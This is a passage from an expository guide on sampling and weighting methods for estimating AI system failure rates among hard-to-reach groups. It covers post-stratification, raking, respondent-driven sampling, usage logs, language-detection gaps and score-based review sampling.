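The timing of recruitment can also determine whom a test represents. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects English speech from people with five conditions and runs competitions with it. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which used recordings from 524 people whom the university had found with the help of patient organisations. Most of the recordings date from months in 2023 when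 the project was recruiting only people with Parkinson's disease, who therefore account for 75.9% of the test audio. The winning team's system had a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for the best freely available model without further training. These results are mainly about Parkinson's disease, because the final test set had too few speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for a separate analysis.

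In a second competition, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, measured the share of wrong characters and grouped the results by how accurately another recogniser transcribed each speaker. For 124 new speakers reading or saying sentences that were not in the training data, their model's error rate was 1.9% in the easiest group and 30.6% in the hardest. The overall error rate for these speakers was 6.4% on new sentences but 2.6% on sentences from the training data, so a fair test needs new prompts as well as new speakers.

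Studies of accents and ethnic varieties find smaller gaps. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues reported that five commercial services had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers in the United States. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four services on speakers from the Pacific Northwest and found average error rates of 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican Americans. The choice of service mattered at least as much, since Amazon's error rate for its worst-served group (13%) was lower than Apple's for its best-served group (14%).

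### Matching the sample to known totals

When inclusion probabilities are unknown, evaluators can still correct a sample's make-up. In *post-stratification*, the evaluator divides participants into cells, such as women over 60 in the north, and weights each cell's failure rate by its share of the target population:

estimated failure rate = Σ (*N_g*/*N*) × *r_g*

Here *N_g* is the number of people in population cell *g* and *r_g* is the failure rate among participants in that cell. Nguyen and colleagues did this with the five conditions in their development panel of 41 speakers, using the organisers' published counts for the hidden test sets.

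| Condition | Speakers in the panel | Speakers in the hidden test sets | Character error rate in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 13 | 4.76% |
| ALS | 10 | 66 | 4.95% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 58 | 8.49% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 32 | 7.00% |
| Stroke | 4 | 24 | 8.56% |

Parkinson's disease, the condition with the lowest error rate, accounted for 27% of the panel's speakers but only 7% of those in the hidden sets. Reweighting by condition raised the estimate from 6.09% to 6.79%. The model's error rate on the first hidden set was 7.87%, so reweighting closed about 40% of the gap. With only 41 speakers, chance could explain the rest. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a small panel has few of the speakers who are hardest to understand, and reweighting by condition can't fix that. If the four people who had had a stroke spoke more clearly than most stroke survivors,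 giving them more weight would still leave the less clear speakers unrepresented.

An evaluator can use *raking* instead when they know the population's totals for each characteristic but not for their combinations. In an invented population, half the people are young (under 50) and half are rural. Of 100 participants, 50 are young and urban, 10 young and rural, 30 older and urban, and 10 older and rural. The evaluator first weights the sample so that half of it is young, then adjusts the weights so that half is rural. The second step lowers the young share to 46%, but repeating both steps soon produces weights that match both totals.

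Both methods assume that, within a cell, people who take part have the same failure rate as people who don't. This assumption is least plausible for hard-to-sample groups. A 70-year-old villager who joins an online study is probably better with computers than her neighbours, but her results are weighted to represent all of them. The evaluator can't test the assumption with the study's data, because it concerns people who aren't in the study.

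The methods also need population figures, which are often missing. Censuses count people by age, sex and region and sometimes by language, but rarely by dialect, and their disability questions seldom identify slurred speech. Matching a sample of dialect speakers to the age distribution of the whole country would be wrong if the dialect survives mainly among older people. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, which makes estimates for small cells more stable, needs the same counts.

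### Online panels and false members

Online panels let evaluators find rare groups cheaply, because they can ask all the members of a million-person panel whether they speak a given dialect. But panellists are paid if they say yes, which encourages false claims. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 panellists belong to a group and 2% of the others falsely claim to. There are then 1,000 true members and 1,980 false claimants, so about two thirds of those who say they belong do not. If the system fails 40% of the time for true members and 5% of the time for false claimants, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of about 17%. This dilution gets worse as the group gets rarer, even if nearly everyone on the panel is honest.

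Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, warn that impostors can make up a large share of responses when researchers recruit rare populations. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study that used Amazon's crowdsourcing site to recruit people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 workers started it, and all but 33 left when the researchers asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have been genuine reviewers who didn't want the bother, but probably not most.

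In 2021, Pew Research Center put the same questions to about 5,000 people from each of six sources and reported the results in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. Three sources were opt-in samples of people who had responded to advertisements or signed up for rewards, and three were panels that recruit from randomly selected home addresses. Across 25 questions with reliable government figures for subgroups, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points and the address-based panels by 2.3. For adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, the opt-in error was about 11 points, compared with less than 4 on the address-based panels. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in error was only 2.6 points.

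Pew had weighted all six samples to the same population figures, but this had not solved the problem, apparently because some opt-in respondents gave false answers. According to government data, about 0.1% of adults received three or four of the benefits in the questionnaire, such as food stamps and unemployment pay, in the previous year. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% of all respondents and 16% to 19% of those who called themselves Hispanic reported this. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes another experiment, in which 24% of self-described Hispanic respondents said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. People who say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying for a paid survey will also say they are Hispanic, so an evaluator who increases the weight of the "Hispanic" cell gives their false answers more weight too.

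Some checks help to remove bogus respondents. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three checks on 11,114 opt-in respondents. One was a set of trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had), and 18% of respondents failed at least one. Removing those respondents cut the share who answered yes to at least ten of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. An automated screening service did nearly as well on this measure but rejected almost half the sample. Matching names and addresses to voter records, the strictest-looking check, raised the share to 12%. Honest respondents had often declined to give their address, while many dishonest ones had supplied details that matched someone in the records.

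An evaluator who demands identity documents from a distrustful minority may drive away genuine members before impostors. For language groups, a short conversation with a native speaker is probably a better check. A written language test no longer proves much, because an impostor can translate it with a chatbot.

### Why a larger biased sample does not help

Kawano and colleagues simulated selection bias in the choice of answers for grading. They used PRISM, a public collection of conversations in which people rated each answer from a language model on a scale from 1 to 100 and chose the one they preferred. Preferred answers averaged 81.7 and rejected ones 54.1. Because PRISM contains a rating for all 68,371 answers, they could compare any sample with the ratings of the full set. They drew samples in which a preferred answer was only 0.54 times as likely to be selected as a rejected one, then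 analysed them as if they were random.

The estimates of average satisfaction were too low. The published figures imply a shortfall of three to four points on the rating scale. The shortfall stayed about the same as the samples grew, but the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so their coverage fell far below 95%. Predicted ratings from another language model did not solve the problem, because that model scored preferred answers only about 5 points higher than rejected ones and so missed most of the difference that was distorting the sample.

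The bias was no worse than in a typical opt-in panel. At a sample size of 5% of all answers, the correlation between an answer's selection and its rating was only 0.029 in magnitude. An identity published by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng in 2018 shows why such a weak correlation matters:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between selection and outcome, *N* and *n* are the sizes of the population and the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. If *ρ* is 0.029 and the sample is 5% of the population, the error is about 0.13 standard deviations. The biased sample of some 3,400 ratings is therefore no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 63, which has a typical error of the same size.

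In this simulation, post-stratification would have removed the bias, because PRISM records which answers people preferred and selection depended on nothing else. Conversations with a deployed chatbot often reach human graders because of a complaint or an automatic flag. The same correction works there only if the operator records why each conversation was selected and has graders check a random sample of unflagged conversations.

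## Recruiting through participants' own acquaintances

Recruiting through lists, meeting places and organisations misses people who avoid them, but many of those people have friends who would take part in a study. In snowball sampling, the evaluator starts with a few members of the group and asks them to recruit others, who recruit others in turn. Some AI researchers already recruit this way. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who ask chatbots for advice on communicating with others, recruited 26 participants through social media posts, referrals and deliberate selection. Researchers testing AI agents have also recruited by referral in Nigeria.

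Snowball sampling suits interviews, where the aim is to hear a range of experiences, but it can distort an estimate of the failure rate. People who know many others in the group have more chances to be invited, so the sample contains too many of them. They may also encounter fewer failures, for example because friends have shown them how to word a request. The result also depends on where recruiting starts. If the evaluator begins at a university, most early recruits will be students.

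### Seeds, coupons and waves

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997. It is a form of snowball sampling that limits how many people each participant can recruit and collects the information needed to correct for differences in participants' social networks. Health researchers use it mainly for groups at high risk of HIV, such as people who inject drugs. In *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling*, Khabbazian, Hanlon and colleagues (2016) report over 460 studies that used the method.

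Gile, Johnston and Salganik (2012), in *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling*, analyse 12 typical studies from the Dominican Republic, with a total of 3,866 participants. Local organisations and outreach workers chose the first participants, known as *seeds*. Each seed gave an interview and left with numbered coupons to pass to other members of the group. Anyone who brought a coupon to the interview site could take part and received coupons in turn. The seeds' recruits form the first *wave*, the people they recruit form the second, and so on. The coupon numbers show who recruited whom without anyone having to give the researchers a friend's name.

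Participants earned the equivalent of $9 for the interview and $3 for each person they recruited, up to three people. The limit prevents a few sociable seeds from filling the sample with their own friends. The sample has to grow through longer chains instead, and each successive wave depends less on who the seeds were. If everyone recruits two people, a sample that starts with ten seeds reaches 310 participants after four waves.

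The interviewers also asked about each participant's acquaintances in the group. For drug users, they first asked how many other users the person knew, then how many of those lived or worked in the province, how many of those were at least 15 years old, and how many of those the person had seen in the past week. The last number served as the participant's number of contacts.

### Weighting people by their number of contacts

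The usual way to analyse such a sample, which Volz and Heckathorn published in 2008, treats recruitment as a random walk. In this model, a single coupon moves through the group. Whoever holds it passes it to one of their contacts at random, and people can receive it more than once.

Suppose that, at some step, each person's chance of holding the coupon is proportional to their number of contacts, so it is 20*c* for someone with 20 contacts and 5*c* for someone with five, where *c* is a constant. The holder is equally likely to pass the coupon to any of their contacts, so the chance that a particular person holds it and passes it to a particular contact is 20*c*/20 or 5*c*/5, which is *c* in both cases. Someone with 20 contacts then has a 20*c* chance of receiving the coupon at the next step, and someone with five has a 5*c* chance, the same as before. If chains of acquaintance connect the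 whole group, and at least three people all know one another, the chances settle into this pattern whoever held the coupon first.

A person with 20 contacts is then four times as likely to enter the sample as a person with five and should count a quarter as much. This gives the Volz–Heckathorn estimator:

estimated failure rate = Σ (*yᵢ*/*dᵢ*) / Σ (1/*dᵢ*)

Both sums run over the participants. As before, *yᵢ* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *dᵢ* is person *i*'s number of contacts. The formula is a version of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator that uses contact counts in place of unknown inclusion probabilities. Dividing by the second sum means the evaluator needs to know only people's relative chances of selection, not the size of the group.

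In an invented example, 100 speakers of a small language each give a chatbot one request. Sixty of them have 20 contacts, and the chatbot fails 6 of these people. The other 40 have five contacts, and it fails 12 of them. The raw failure rate is 18/100, or 18%. The weighted rate is

(6/20 + 12/5) / (60/20 + 40/5) = 2.7/11 ≈ 24.5%

The failure rate is 10% among the well-connected people and 30% among the others. Well-connected people make up 60% of the sample, but the weights imply they are only about 27% of the group. However, the unequal weights alone raise the variance of the corrected estimate by about 45%.

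### When the sample takes in much of the group

In practice, nobody takes part twice. This makes little difference in a large group, but in a small one the sample may include most of the well-connected people, and their chance of selection can't rise above 100%. If everyone takes part, everyone has the same chance of selection, so the raw rate is correct. The Volz–Heckathorn formula would overcorrect by still giving well-connected people less weight.

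Gile and Handcock (2009), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, simulated this problem in a population where 20% of people were labelled infected. When infected people had three times as many contacts as others and the sample included 95% of the population, every estimate of that share was below 10%.

Gile (2010), in *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation*, corrects for this by modelling recruitment as successive sampling. The model draws people one at a time, with chances proportional to their contacts, from those who have not yet taken part. The evaluator supplies the size of the group, and the calculation then goes as follows:

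1. Use the simple weights to estimate how many people in the group have each number of contacts.
2. Simulate a few thousand samples from such a group, and count how often people with each number of contacts get in.
3. Use these inclusion probabilities to revise the estimate from step 1, and repeat. Gile found three rounds sufficient.

In the example of the 100 speakers, this correction gives a failure rate of about 21% if the group has 150 members, 23% if it has 300 and 24% if it has 1,000. In the group of 150, about 92% of the well-connected members and 47% of the others are in the sample, so well-connected members are about twice as likely as the others to be sampled, instead of four times as likely.

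The size of the group can matter just as much in real data. Gile analysed a sample of 285 drug users in a Caribbean city where the total number of drug users was unknown. The estimated share with HIV ranged from 6.2% if the city had 301 drug users to 9.6% if it had 6,000. Still, in most of Gile's simulations, even a size figure that was off by half the number of unsampled people, in either direction, gave less bias than the uncorrected formula.

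A census may give the number of people who speak a language. For groups that no census counts, researchers often use capture-recapture. They might hand out 200 distinctive key rings to members of the group and later ask a separate sample of members whether they received one. If 10% did, the group has about 2,000 members. This assumes that people who received a key ring are as likely as other members to be in the second sample.

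*Estimating Hidden Population Size using Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Handcock, Gile and Mar, 2012) estimates a group's size from the referral sample itself. Well-connected people tend to enter the sample first, so a quick fall in participants' number of contacts from wave to wave suggests that the sample has already reached much of the group. The method needs no further data collection, but its estimates are imprecise. A sample of 184 sex workers in one part of El Salvador gave a 95% interval of 481 to 1,998 for the group's size. For men who have sex with men in the city of San Miguel, the interval was 200 to 7,048.

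Running out of recruits is a cruder sign that a group is small. Three of the 12 Dominican studies fell short of their target because participants could find nobody else to recruit. Gile points out that this may reflect the number of people who are connected and willing to take part more than the size of the whole group.

### Chains that stay in one part of the network

The random-walk argument requires a connected network, and in practice recruitment must also move around that network within a few waves. This is difficult if people mostly know others like themselves (*homophily*). Gile tested the effect of homophily in simulated populations of 1,000 people, of whom 20% were infected. Each sample had 500 participants and started from ten infected seeds. The table shows how far the Volz–Heckathorn estimate typically was from the true 20%, measured as root-mean-square error.

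| Chance that two infected people know each other, relative to a mixed pair | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.7 percentage points |
| 2 times as high | 1.9 points |
| 3 times | 2.3 points |
| 5 times | 3.9 points |
| 13 times | 12.3 points |

A simple random sample of the same size would have a typical error of about 1.3 points. The successive-sampling correction barely helped, with an error of 12.0 points in the last case.

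Choosing better seeds removes only part of the problem. When Gile and Handcock simulated seeds chosen without regard to infection, the estimates showed no appreciable bias, but their variance was 3.5 times as high at the strongest level of homophily as at the level of five. When the seeds were unrepresentative, longer chains reduced the bias, which was smaller with six seeds and six waves than with 20 seeds and four waves. Leaving the seeds and the first wave out of the analysis almost eliminated the remaining bias. Leaving out further waves biased the estimates in the opposite direction, because the infected people in those waves could not enter the sample again later.

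Rocha, Thorson and colleagues (2015), in *Respondent-driven sampling bias induced by clustering and community structure in social networks*, simulated samples of up to 500 from populations of 10,000 in which 25% of people had a given trait. The populations were divided into communities with few links between them. When the trait was concentrated in the smallest communities and the communities were strongly separated, the estimates missed the true value by an average of at least 45% (about 11 percentage points). With weak separation, the lowest average error was about 15% (4 points). Rocha and colleagues call this measure "average bias", but it also includes random error. A simple random sample of 500 would miss by about 6% on average.

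The design effect in the strongly separated networks was as high as 40, which makes 500 participants about as informative as 12 or 13 people chosen at random. In five real networks, built from emails, school friendships and messages on a dating site, it was mostly between 1 and 3. An evaluator might plan for a design effect of 2 or 3 but should check for signs of a larger one, because none of these networks came from a hard-to-reach group.

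Gile, Johnston and Salganik recommend two plots that field teams can draw while recruitment is still under way. A *convergence plot* shows how the estimate changes as participants come in. For drug users in the city of Barahona, the estimated share who used drugs every day kept rising. The first 50 participants gave an estimate of 8% and the last 50 gave 67%, so the early part of the sample was unrepresentative. A *bottleneck plot* shows a separate estimate for the recruits descended from each seed. In Santo Domingo, three seeds produced most of the sample of men who have sex with men, and one of the three chains gave a very different estimate of daily drug use from the other two, which suggests separate communities with different habits.

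Neither plot can reveal a community that no chain has reached. If all the seeds live in the capital and every coupon stays there, both plots may look fine. Evaluators therefore need to learn the group's main divisions beforehand and choose seeds from each.

Evaluators can also ask participants to give their coupons to particular kinds of friends. Khabbazian and colleagues give the example of a group split between east and west, where 90% of each person's friends live on the same side as that person. Normally only 10% of referrals would cross the divide. If each participant flips a coin to decide which side the next recruit should come from, half of referrals will cross it. The evaluator then has to change the weights, because selection no longer depends only on the number of contacts. Khabbazian and colleagues also propose requests that can be used when the divisions aren't known in advance,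 based on which of a participant's friends know each other, but say that these need more work before use in the field.

### Mutual ties, contact counts and the passing of coupons

The weights also assume that ties are mutual, so that anyone who could recruit a person could also be recruited by that person. In the Dominican studies, interviewers asked returning participants whether the people they gave coupons to would have given them one had the roles been reversed. About 88% of the answers were yes, ranging from 74% to 98% across the 12 studies. The lowest figure came from drug users in Barahona, where participants may have been selling their coupons.

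Contact counts were much less reliable. Interviewers repeated the questions when participants returned about two weeks later, and the rank correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.17 to 0.47 (1 would mean that ordering participants by their answers gave the same order both times). About 10% of participants said they knew more people who had already taken part than they had contacts in total. Errors in low counts matter most, because a person who has two contacts but reports one gets twice the correct weight.

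Gile, Johnston and Salganik checked how much this mattered by calculating disease rates with both sets of counts. The median difference was 1 percentage point and the largest was 8. But many of the diseases were rare, and in about a quarter of the comparisons the estimate changed by more than half its original value. An AI evaluator estimating a failure rate of a few percent would face the same problem.

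The assumption that participants choose recruits at random from their contacts is probably the least realistic. Drug users in the Dominican studies reported how many of their contacts had jobs and whether the people who received their coupons did. At every site, the share with jobs was higher among coupon recipients than among all contacts, and higher still among those who came to the interview. Some of the difference may arise because people prefer to describe their friends as employed, but it could also mean that the samples contained too many people with jobs. In Gile and Handcock's simulations, making an infected contact 20% more likely to receive a coupon raised the estimates. In a chatbot study, participants may choose the friends who are best with computers, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

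Some people refuse a coupon or never use it. Refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 56.5% across the Dominican studies, and between 26% and 69% of attempts to recruit an eligible person failed. Teams can ask recruiters why people refused. The most common reason was fear of being identified as a member of the group, which could also discourage speakers of a stigmatised dialect. Low participation shortens the recruitment chains, and Rocha and colleagues advise aiming for a response rate above 40%.

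The weighted rate depends on so many doubtful assumptions that it isn't always better than the raw one. Nesterko and Blitzstein (2012), in *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling*, compared the two in simulated samples of 300. In networks where people with similar values knew each other, the raw average had less bias and less variance in every setting. Where people with higher values had more contacts, the weighted average did better unless participants sought out recruits unlike themselves. An evaluator should report both rates and compare the failure rates for people with many contacts and people with few. If these are about the same, weighting mostly adds noise. If they differ as much as in the example above (10% and 30%), the raw rate could be badly wrong.

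### Would it work for testing AI systems?

A search of research papers published since 2023 found no AI evaluation that used respondent-driven sampling with its weights, though one search could have missed some. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of how people use ChatGPT, offered a similar incentive for referrals, paying participants $10 plus $2 for each friend they referred, up to five. But the researchers recruited through flyers on a university campus, and their account of recruitment doesn't mention weighting by number of contacts. How well the full method would work for estimating AI failure rates is therefore a matter of judgement.

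Speakers of a minority language are a promising group for this kind of recruitment because they usually know other speakers. Their networks may still be deeply divided, for example between the home region and emigrants, or between two religious communities. If few ties cross such a divide, it is safer to study each side separately and combine the results using outside figures for the size of each side, as Gile and Handcock recommend for very divided groups.

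Referral sampling is poorly suited to people with a rare speech impairment. Many may know nobody else with the same condition, so no coupon can reach them, and the formula has no weight for someone with zero contacts. Those who do know each other may have met through a clinic or a patient association. A referral chain would then reach much the same people as recruitment through that organisation, but would require extra assumptions.

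Even in a well-connected group, friends are likely to experience similar failures. They may share a dialect, buy the same cheap phone, use the same mobile network or teach each other how to phrase requests. Telling a failure rate of 10% from one of 20% takes 199 independent observations per group. With one request per person, a design effect of 2 raises that to about 400 people, and a design effect of 40 raises it to nearly 8,000, more than some language communities have. The similarity between friends' failures depends on the task. If a voice assistant fails mainly because of an accent, the failures will cluster by town or family, but if a chatbot makes arithmetic mistakes more or less at random, it hardly matters who recruited whom. Evaluators can investigate this similarity by recording each participant's dialect, phone and experience with AI, and by drawing a bottleneck plot of the failure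 rate.

To estimate the failure rate among speakers who already use chatbots, it is better to recruit any adult speaker, count contacts among all adult speakers and calculate the rate for chatbot users afterwards. The weighted formula works for such a subgroup without changes. If only chatbot users were eligible, participants often couldn't say how many eligible contacts they have, because people often don't know which of their acquaintances use chatbots. The recruitment chains would also break wherever a user's friends are all non-users.

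Online recruitment would be cheaper than an interview site, but a coupon sent as an ordinary web link could end up in a group chat with hundreds of people, so each link should work only once. The evaluator also has to guard against false members, since a participant who is paid for each recruit has a reason to send people who don't speak the language. The short conversation with a native speaker suggested for online panels would help here too.

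A website could also let people enter the sample more than once, as the random-walk argument assumes. Homan, Silenzio and Sell (2013), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling in Online Social Networks*, propose counting a participant's answers again and issuing new coupons each time another person recruits them. To stop friends from recruiting each other repeatedly for the money, they forbid any referral that would close a loop, such as A recruiting B and B then recruiting A. They tested the procedure only on simulated networks, with participants who always recruited at random. It was nearly as accurate as an ideal random walk in most conditions, but did worse when all the seeds were infected and infected people had only slightly more contacts than others.

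## Records of real use

Recruiting participants takes months and often yields only a few hundred people, whereas a company that runs a chatbot already has millions of conversations in which people describe their own tasks in their own words. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in mid-2024. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two thirds of countries. It was more prominent in poorer countries, and leisure in richer ones. An evaluator who gave every country the same mix of test questions would therefore get the failure rate on users' own tasks wrong for many countries.

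However, a log is a sampling frame that contains only the product's users, and bad experiences can keep people out of it.

### People who never start

*Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew survey which found that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. ChatGPT's usage records leave these people out, and recruiting from an online panel doesn't fill the gap. When Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues questioned 500 American workers on the survey site Prolific, fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot.

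To find out what non-adopters need, researchers interviewed 23 people who had used chatbots at most ten times. Pilot sessions had shown that such people find it very hard to imagine uses for a chatbot and that examples would steer their answers, so the interviewers asked people about the greatest difficulties in their daily lives. The researchers then surveyed 230 people on Prolific, of whom 136 used chatbots every few months at most and 94 used them regularly.

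In the survey, rural residents were 40% less likely than city dwellers to be regular users, and women were 30% less likely than men. People without a two-year degree were much less likely to be regular users than those with a professional degree or doctorate. Non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to count physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to count caring for others. Regular users gave more weight to creative work, reading and writing. Interviewees wanted help with insurance, immigration and pensions, and some had trouble typing or submitting documents online. One had abandoned a degree because of discomfort with computers. Many were willing to try a chatbot but had nobody to show them how.

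The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts, and everyone in the study spoke English and had internet access. Of the 136 non-adopters in the survey, 98 used chatbots occasionally. The researchers balanced the two groups, so the ratios don't describe the American public. The study did not measure how often a chatbot would fail non-adopters. An evaluator could estimate this by asking them to bring real tasks to a supervised session and grading the results.

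People may use a chatbot less if it handles their language poorly. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) compared AI use in 147 countries and territories. In countries whose main language has little text online, 9.9% of working-age people used AI tools, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the lower group's usage. The 95% interval ran from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of three alternative calculations gave intervals that just included zero. The classification of countries is also rough. It counts Benin and Chad as having a well-resourced language, presumably because French is official there, although many of their people mainly speak other languages.

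### People who give up or switch to English

In a hypothetical example, 100 members of a group use a chatbot equally often. It fails 10% of the time for half of them and 50% for the other half, so the overall failure rate is 30%. If 40 of the people with the higher failure rate stop using it and everyone else continues as before, the logged failure rate falls to 16.7%, although the system has not improved.

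When users from a group leave, retraining on the remaining users can make the system worse for that group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) gives a simulated example in which a model starts out about equally accurate for two groups of equal size. Users are more likely to leave if they encounter more errors. By chance, one group shrinks slightly. The next model fits the larger group a little better, so more of the smaller group leaves. After 500 rounds, the smaller group has almost disappeared from the data, and the model makes many errors for its members.

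Evidence from real users is mixed on whether errors drive people away. One participant in *MonitrLLM* stopped because further troubleshooting felt like "too much work". Another kept to "simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well", so that person's later conversations would make the system look better. But *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that undergraduates who had received faulty answers were less likely to stop using ChatGPT. One student persisted through 141 turns of errors. The correlation doesn't prove that errors are harmless, because people who use a chatbot more also have more chances to see it fail.

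An evaluator can reduce this bias by following everyone who starts in a given month, including people who have only one conversation. Daepp and Slaughter left out users with fewer than five conversations because they wanted to study regular users. In a study of failure rates, the same rule would remove many of the people who gave up early.

Other people keep using AI but switch languages. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where the local language is Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba). Of these students, 83% mainly used it with friends, but 67% mostly used English with AI. English also dominated their test conversations, although this may be partly because the chatbot opened in English. Students with weak English may get worse answers, as the fluency tests by Zhou and colleagues suggest, and any failures in the log would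 count towards the rate for English.

Logs rarely show whether speakers of other languages switched to English or never started using the AI. In Africa and Asia, Daepp and Slaughter found that the share of users who mostly wrote in English was often larger than the estimated share of the population that knows English. Switching alone can't explain this, since people can only switch to a language they know. Unless the estimates are wrong, English speakers must have been more likely to become users, or the language-detection software must have misclassified other languages as English.

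### Inferring the group from the text

Logs rarely record what language or dialect a user speaks, so evaluators infer it from the text. A typical language detector uses words and word fragments to assign probabilities, totaling 100%, to the languages it knows, then reports the most probable one. It therefore gives only one label to a message that mixes two languages, and it always mislabels a language it doesn't know. Bush and colleagues point out that langid.py, a widely used detector, does not cover Papiamentu.

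Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, tested ways to find both languages in mixed sentences. When they accepted every language to which the detector GlotLID gave a probability above 10%, they got exactly the right pair in 9% of cases. A better method identifies the main language, removes the words that fit it and then examines the rest. With a detector retrained on single words, this method got 39% of mixed sentences right, and a refinement improved on that. GlotLID also had difficulty with short texts. It gave the correct language an average probability of 98% for whole sentences but only 31% for single words, and it labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

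In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) reported results for five language detectors on text that mixes two languages. Even when they counted each detector's two most probable languages, the best result for any language pair was 16%, and most were near zero. The detectors usually recognised one of the two languages and were strongly biased towards dominant languages such as English.

These errors can distort a failure rate considerably. In an invented example, a group has 2,000 conversations. The detector flags 1,500 of them, and the AI fails in 150 of these (10%). The detector misses the other 500, which are in mixed languages, and the AI fails in 200 of these (40%). The flagged conversations give a failure rate of 10%, but the true rate is 350/2,000, or 17.5%. If the missed conversations are mixed in with about a million others, a random check of 2,000 unflagged conversations will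 find about one of them on average. Finding 50 would take about 100,000 checks.

The example deliberately uses a large gap, between 10% and 40%. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found that models did about 11% worse on average when questions mixed languages. A drop of that size would mean a failure rate of about 20% for the missed conversations and 12.5% for the group. Mixing within a message may also be uncommon, as only about 3% of the messages in Bush and colleagues' study contained more than one language. However, between 28% and 67% of students, depending on the topic and the chatbot, changed language at least once between messages, so a single label for a whole conversation would often be incomplete.

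False alarms cause a separate error. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the million other conversations, it adds 1,000 conversations to the 1,500 genuine ones. If the system fails in 5% of the wrongly flagged conversations, the flagged sample's failure rate falls to 8%. A native speaker can remove false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but missed conversations are much harder to find.

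A second clue, whether the same person has another conversation that was flagged, can narrow the search. Suppose that 400 of the 500 missed conversations belong to people who also have a flagged conversation, and that these people have 4,000 unflagged conversations in total. A random check of 400 of those would find about 40 of the missed ones. With the right weights, this would raise the estimate from 10% to about 16%. The estimate would still leave out people who always mix languages.

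Test data for detectors can also leave out the text that detectors miss. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a test set covering 109 languages, *CommonLID*, by using existing detectors to choose web pages for native speakers to label. They acknowledge that this selects only text that some detector already recognises. But they considered it unrealistic to have speakers of small languages search random web pages, for the same reason that random checks fail in the example above. Detectors may therefore miss more text than such tests suggest.

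### Choosing conversations for review

Reviewing conversations that drew a complaint or an automatic flag is a good way to find serious failures, but it can't show how common they are. If an AI fails two groups equally often, but majority users report one failure in 10 and members of a small group report one in 50, the failure rate will look five times as high for the majority. Some users also don't notice when an answer is wrong. One person in *MonitrLLM* rated a conversation 4 out of 5 although about 10% of the information was inaccurate. Kawano and colleagues note that the reviewed conversations can't show whether a correction for this kind of selection is right.

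Simple random sampling avoids the problem but finds few failures when they are rare. A third method oversamples conversations with a high risk score, then gives them less weight in the estimate. The table compares these methods for an invented log of 100,000 conversations with 1,000 serious failures. A classifier gives a high score to 5,000 conversations, including 600 of the failures. Graders can review 1,000 conversations.

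| Conversations reviewed | Failures found on average | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a high score | 120 | 12% (the true rate is 1%) |
| 1,000 at random | 10 | 1% ± 0.62 points |
| 200 with a high score, 800 others | 27 | 1% ± 0.48 points |
| 500 with a high score, 500 others | 62 | 1% ± 0.56 points |

The last design finds more than twice as many failures as the one above it but gives a less precise estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 400 failures with low scores, and the last design reviews fewer low-scoring conversations. The best design therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants examples of failures or an accurate failure rate.

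The same approach can help find members of a group. Instead of a risk score, the evaluator can use the probability that a language detector gives to the group's language, even if the detector ranks another language first.

### Pinterest's daily samples

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used score-based sampling every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to posts that break a given rule. Each post viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

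weight = views × (risk score + small constant)

The chance of drawing a post is proportional to its weight. The constant gives even posts with very low scores a chance of selection, and posts without a score get a typical one. A language model then decides whether each sampled post breaks the rule, and people check a random sample of its decisions. The risk score therefore affects which posts the system examines but not whether they count as violations. The final calculation corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

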